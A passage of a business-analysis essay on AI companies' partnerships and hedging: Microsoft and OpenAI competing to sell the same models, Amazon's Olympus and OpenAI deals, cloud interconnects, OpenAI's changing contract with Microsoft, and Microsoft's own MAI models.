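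## Partners that compete and look for alternatives

McLaughlin has written about labs that can't get enough servers from their partner and about providers that have built their products around one lab. Both have a reason to look for a second partner. He has also written about partners that get in each other's way when selling.

Partners compete for customers when they offer the same business much the same product. This is different from hedging, in which a company builds or buys a substitute for something its partner supplies. Microsoft's sales staff could compete with OpenAI for a customer at a time when Microsoft had no real substitute for OpenAI's models, and Amazon could develop a substitute for Anthropic's models while reselling them.

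### The same models from two sellers

"OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers", by Holmes and McLaughlin, came out in The Information in the second half of March 2023, judging by its place in the site's list of Holmes's articles. They reported that Microsoft's investment gave it the right to sell OpenAI's software through Azure, while OpenAI continued to license it directly. Both companies charged the same price, a fraction of a cent per query. Microsoft's salespeople therefore had to praise OpenAI's technology while persuading customers not to buy it from OpenAI.

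In 2023, a business could connect its software to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), which passes requests to a model and returns the answers. It could buy this access from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure. The models ran on Microsoft servers either way, so the customer was mainly choosing between the two companies' contracts, support and security terms.

Microsoft's sales pitch focused on those terms. EMARKETER's *Trouble is brewing in Microsoft-OpenAI collaboration, increasing acquisition likelihood* summarized The Information's reporting that Microsoft had told Azure sales staff to describe OpenAI's own licenses as good for experimentation but short on security and privacy features. The pitch helped win over Touchcast, a software startup. OpenAI also had an advantage, because it was slow to give Microsoft new software to resell, including its Whisper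 model. The headline suggested that the friction made an acquisition more likely, but Microsoft has remained a minority shareholder.

The companies also shared the money. Holmes and McLaughlin described Microsoft's part as a share of OpenAI's profits, while later reports describe shares of revenue, at 20% in each direction. At those later rates, when a customer spent $100 with OpenAI or on Azure, the company that made the sale kept $80 and its partner got $20, ignoring the cost of servers. Each company therefore earned four times as much from winning a customer as from losing one to its partner, though even that was better than losing the customer to Google.

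Nvidia was in a similar position, since it sold chips to cloud providers and also offered computing directly to their customers. Gardizy and McLaughlin examined this around December 2024 in "Nvidia Says It Could Build a Cloud Business Rivaling AWS. Is That Possible?" McIntyre (2024), in *Nvidia Attacks AWS*, quoted The Information as saying that Nvidia had told investors it could eventually make $150 billion from software and cloud services. That was more than the annual revenue of either Nvidia or AWS at the time.

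So far the answer to the headline's question looks like no. The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research as demand stays low*, citing later reporting by The Information, said Nvidia would now use its cloud service mainly for its own research. Demand had stayed low, partly because Nvidia charged more than the traditional providers. Nvidia had also committed around $13 billion to rent its own chips back from AWS and other cloud providers that were supposed to be its rivals. Nvidia denied any change of strategy.

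### Amazon's substitute for Claude

In "Amazon Develops Video AI Model, Hedging Its Reliance on Anthropic" (The Information, 27 November 2024), McLaughlin and Gardizy reported that Amazon had developed a model that could process images and video as well as text. A customer could describe a scene in text, such as a winning basketball shot, and the model would find it in a video archive. The reporters cited one person with direct knowledge and two people who had spoken with Amazon about its plans. Reuters' *Amazon develops video AI model, The Information reports* (2024) gave the model's code name as Olympus.

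A week earlier, Amazon had said it would double its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. That stake gains value if companies keep choosing Claude, while its own model gives Amazon something else to sell if Anthropic raises prices or favors another cloud.

Olympus was only a partial substitute, though. According to The Decoder's *Amazon develops video-focused AI system "Olympus" to compete with rivals*, Amazon focused on video to make up for weaker performance on text and complex problems, where it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who used Claude for text would have had little reason to switch. A year later, in a solo exclusive for The Information headlined "As AWS Preps New AI Models, Relations With Anthropic Get Complicated" (1 December 2025), McLaughlin wrote that Amazon's attempt to compete with the most advanced models was "still a work in progress".

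In *Amazon Could Pay More for Anthropic Technology Under New Deal*, Perloff reported that Anthropic had renegotiated part of its partnership with Amazon in 2026, making it more expensive for Amazon to use Claude in its own products. She cited two people with knowledge of the discussions. Amazon could have refused to pay more if it had an equally good model of its own. The models it did have may have limited the increase, but they didn't prevent it.

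Amazon also hedged by agreeing in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. OpenAI (2026) said the two companies would develop customized models for Amazon's customer-facing applications, alongside Amazon's own Nova models. The deal looks like a much stronger hedge than Olympus, although it replaces some dependence on one lab with dependence on another.

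Anthropic has also been hedging. Muppidi, Woo and Efrati reported in The Information in May 2026 that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. By the end of June, The Next Web (2026) judged that Amazon and Anthropic both had reasons to depend less on each other. It cited the contract dispute, Amazon's move toward OpenAI and a security report from Amazon that led the US government to order two Anthropic models shut down.

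### Customers that move between clouds

Cloud providers' customers also hedge. McLaughlin's solo July 2025 story in The Information, "Google Finds a Crack in Amazon's Cloud Dominance", opens with The Browser Company, a startup that was developing a web browser called Dia. AWS already ran the other parts of Dia, and the startup asked whether AWS could also handle the AI features. The company expected to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on them, according to a person involved in the discussion. That could have made it one of the largest customers of Bedrock, the AWS service for building AI applications.

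The figure was the startup's own projection, and a young company that wants a good deal from a supplier has reason to be optimistic about its future spending. The next day, Holmes and McLaughlin reported a broader and more useful finding in a newsletter from The Information: Google had gained ground among AI developers because it could serve some models at a much lower price.

Google has since also won business from AI labs, including Thinking Machines, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the lab was keeping data in Google's storage service, Google's Spanner database and a custom cache. This makes it harder to switch providers later, because the lab would have to transfer its data and adapt its software as well as find new chips.

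AWS had long relied on the inconvenience of using rival clouds. On 2 December 2025, McLaughlin and Holmes reported in The Information, in "In a Reversal, AWS Makes it Easier For AI Customers to Use Rival Clouds", that AWS and Google Cloud had just announced they would make it easier for joint customers to move data and run applications across both clouds. They explained that this was more than a routine partnership because AWS executives had spent years insisting that customers could get everything they needed from AWS. The company's one modest concession, five years earlier, was a tool for managing computing jobs on other clouds.

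The new service is a private, encrypted network link between the two companies' data centers. An AWS vice president, quoted by Google Cloud, said customers could activate it in minutes and no longer had to deal with physical equipment. AWS later worked with Microsoft to extend it to Azure. A company that keeps its records on AWS can therefore use a model on another cloud more easily. The headline's "easier" is about right, since companies still have to adapt their software and could still run out of capacity.

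### How OpenAI's contract loosened

The companies' own statements show how OpenAI has tried to depend less on Microsoft. The table compares what Microsoft (2025) announced in January 2025, what OpenAI (2025) announced that October, and what Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's servers | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft gives up first refusal | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
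| Sale of models through the API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology | Contract runs through 2030 | Extended through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Revenue share | Both companies pay | Continues until experts verify AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |
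| Microsoft's stake | No figure | About 27%, worth roughly $135 billion | No new figure |
| New Azure purchases | "Large", no figure | $250 billion | None announced |

Under a right of first refusal, OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before turning to anyone else. The original contract would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work, so a great deal of money depended on a definition that was hard to measure. In October 2025, the companies agreed that independent experts would have to confirm any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, which removed the AGI condition from the revenue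 share (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

OpenAI was free to rent servers from other companies well before it could sell its models through their clouds. Six days after the October announcement, it signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with AWS. OpenAI (2025) said the deal would give it hundreds of thousands of chips, but AWS still couldn't offer its customers the ordinary OpenAI API.

Other companies could resell access to OpenAI's models under the old rules. A brief in The Information's McLaughlin archive describes a $100 million deal for Databricks, a data software company, to offer the latest models to its customers. The deal was compatible with Azure's exclusivity as long as the requests ran on Azure. The companies later confirmed that this was the rule for such partnerships.

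The AWS agreement of February 2026 tested this rule. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The companies also planned a "stateful" service on Bedrock that retains earlier work and tracks continuing projects. A stateless API handles each request separately, so the customer's software must supply the context each time. In a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that Azure remained the exclusive host of stateless APIs and that nothing in the Amazon deal changed the terms between OpenAI and Microsoft.

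The joint statement had said Microsoft was "excited" about the Amazon partnership. Holmes and Muppidi gave a very different account in "How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS", published in The Information on 28 April 2026. They reported that OpenAI had thought its contract allowed the Amazon arrangement, and that Microsoft had disagreed. Nadella and Altman then held a series of meetings, according to people who spoke to leaders at both companies. The companies' announcements are therefore reliable for what the contract says but poor evidence of whether the partners agree.

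Holmes and Efrati had covered the earlier negotiations in The Information, in "Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field". The site's *Google Cloud* page dates the article to 16 October 2025 and credits only Holmes, although the article carries both names. Citing an OpenAI employee, they wrote that OpenAI planned to spend more on servers from Microsoft's rivals, mainly Oracle, than from Microsoft through 2030. Its total budget was $450 billion. Twelve days later, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, more than half of that budget. The plan and the commitment are compatible if some of the Azure spending comes after 2030 or if the budget has grown. OpenAI's statement gave no end date for the Azure purchases.

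McLaughlin's byline isn't on either of these stories or on the articles about the April change that appear in The Information's AWS listing. His colleagues reported the negotiations, but three years earlier he had described the rivalry behind them.

The April agreement also changed the amounts in the $100 example. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of Azure sales, so it keeps all $100. If OpenAI makes the sale itself, it still owes Microsoft $20 until it reaches the cap. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) described this as OpenAI giving up some revenue for the freedom to sell elsewhere. Microsoft should also get a share of what OpenAI earns through AWS, since the February statement said the arrangement had always covered sales through other cloud providers.

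AWS offered a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock the day after OpenAI gained this freedom, and Google was studying how it might work with OpenAI too. Demand was less certain. For *OpenAI's AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, Perloff spoke to six firms that used AWS or advised its customers. They were happy with the models they already had, including Anthropic's and Amazon's, though some said they might evaluate OpenAI's. Six firms is a small sample, and the interviews were about the February deal, before AWS could sell the full range of OpenAI models. Still, three years of exclusivity had given AWS customers time to get used to alternatives.

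### Microsoft's own alternatives

The brief in McLaughlin's archive about Microsoft seeking alternatives to OpenAI in Copilot almost certainly summarized a Reuters exclusive from December 2024, since the subject and date match. Reuters reported that Microsoft was adding its own and other companies' models to reduce costs and rely less on OpenAI. The story also appeared in TelecomLive as *Microsoft works to add non-OpenAI models into 365 Copilot products*. The Information's brief used the word "replace", which is a stronger claim.

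Later events have fit Reuters' wording better. In September 2025, Microsoft let business users of Copilot switch between OpenAI and Anthropic models for certain tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Partners With OpenAI Rival Anthropic on AI Copilot* (2025). Charles Lamanna, the executive who had proposed paying Anthropic that summer, later said the idea was "heresy" at the time. Parekh (2026), drawing on a story in The Information, wrote that Copilot had since moved to a mix of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

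The idea of relying less on OpenAI predated the brief. The Star's *Microsoft works to add non-OpenAI models into 365 Copilot products, sources say* (2024) noted that GitHub had already added models from Anthropic and Google. In autumn 2023, during McLaughlin's absence, Holmes wrote a solo exclusive for The Information on how Microsoft was trying to "lessen its addiction" to OpenAI as costs rose.

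Microsoft was both buying and building substitutes for OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported in March that it was developing a family of models called MAI, including reasoning models for harder questions, which could eventually make it less reliant on OpenAI. Under that October's contract, Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Microsoft was using MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features.

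The quality of the models is harder to judge. In October, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that the head of Microsoft's AI division had told staff its new model outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. An executive speaking to his own staff is hardly neutral. In November, Microsoft introduced seven more models for coding, security and voice. Akten (2026) emphasized their cost in the Turkish report *Microsoft Kendi Yapay Zeka Modellerini Tanıttı*. This suggests that Microsoft wants to move routine work to cheaper models, whether or not it can match OpenAI on the hardest tasks.

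These models reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a supplier, but do much less to reduce its dependence on OpenAI as a customer. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported in August that Microsoft's filings suggested about 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft may save money when Copilot sends a request to an MAI model, but this doesn't replace OpenAI's payments to Azure. The $250 billion commitment ties even more of Azure's future sales to OpenAI. Microsoft's best protection is probably the server shortage. While other customers are waiting for servers, Microsoft could rent them much of the capacity that OpenAI stopped using, though perhaps not at the same price.
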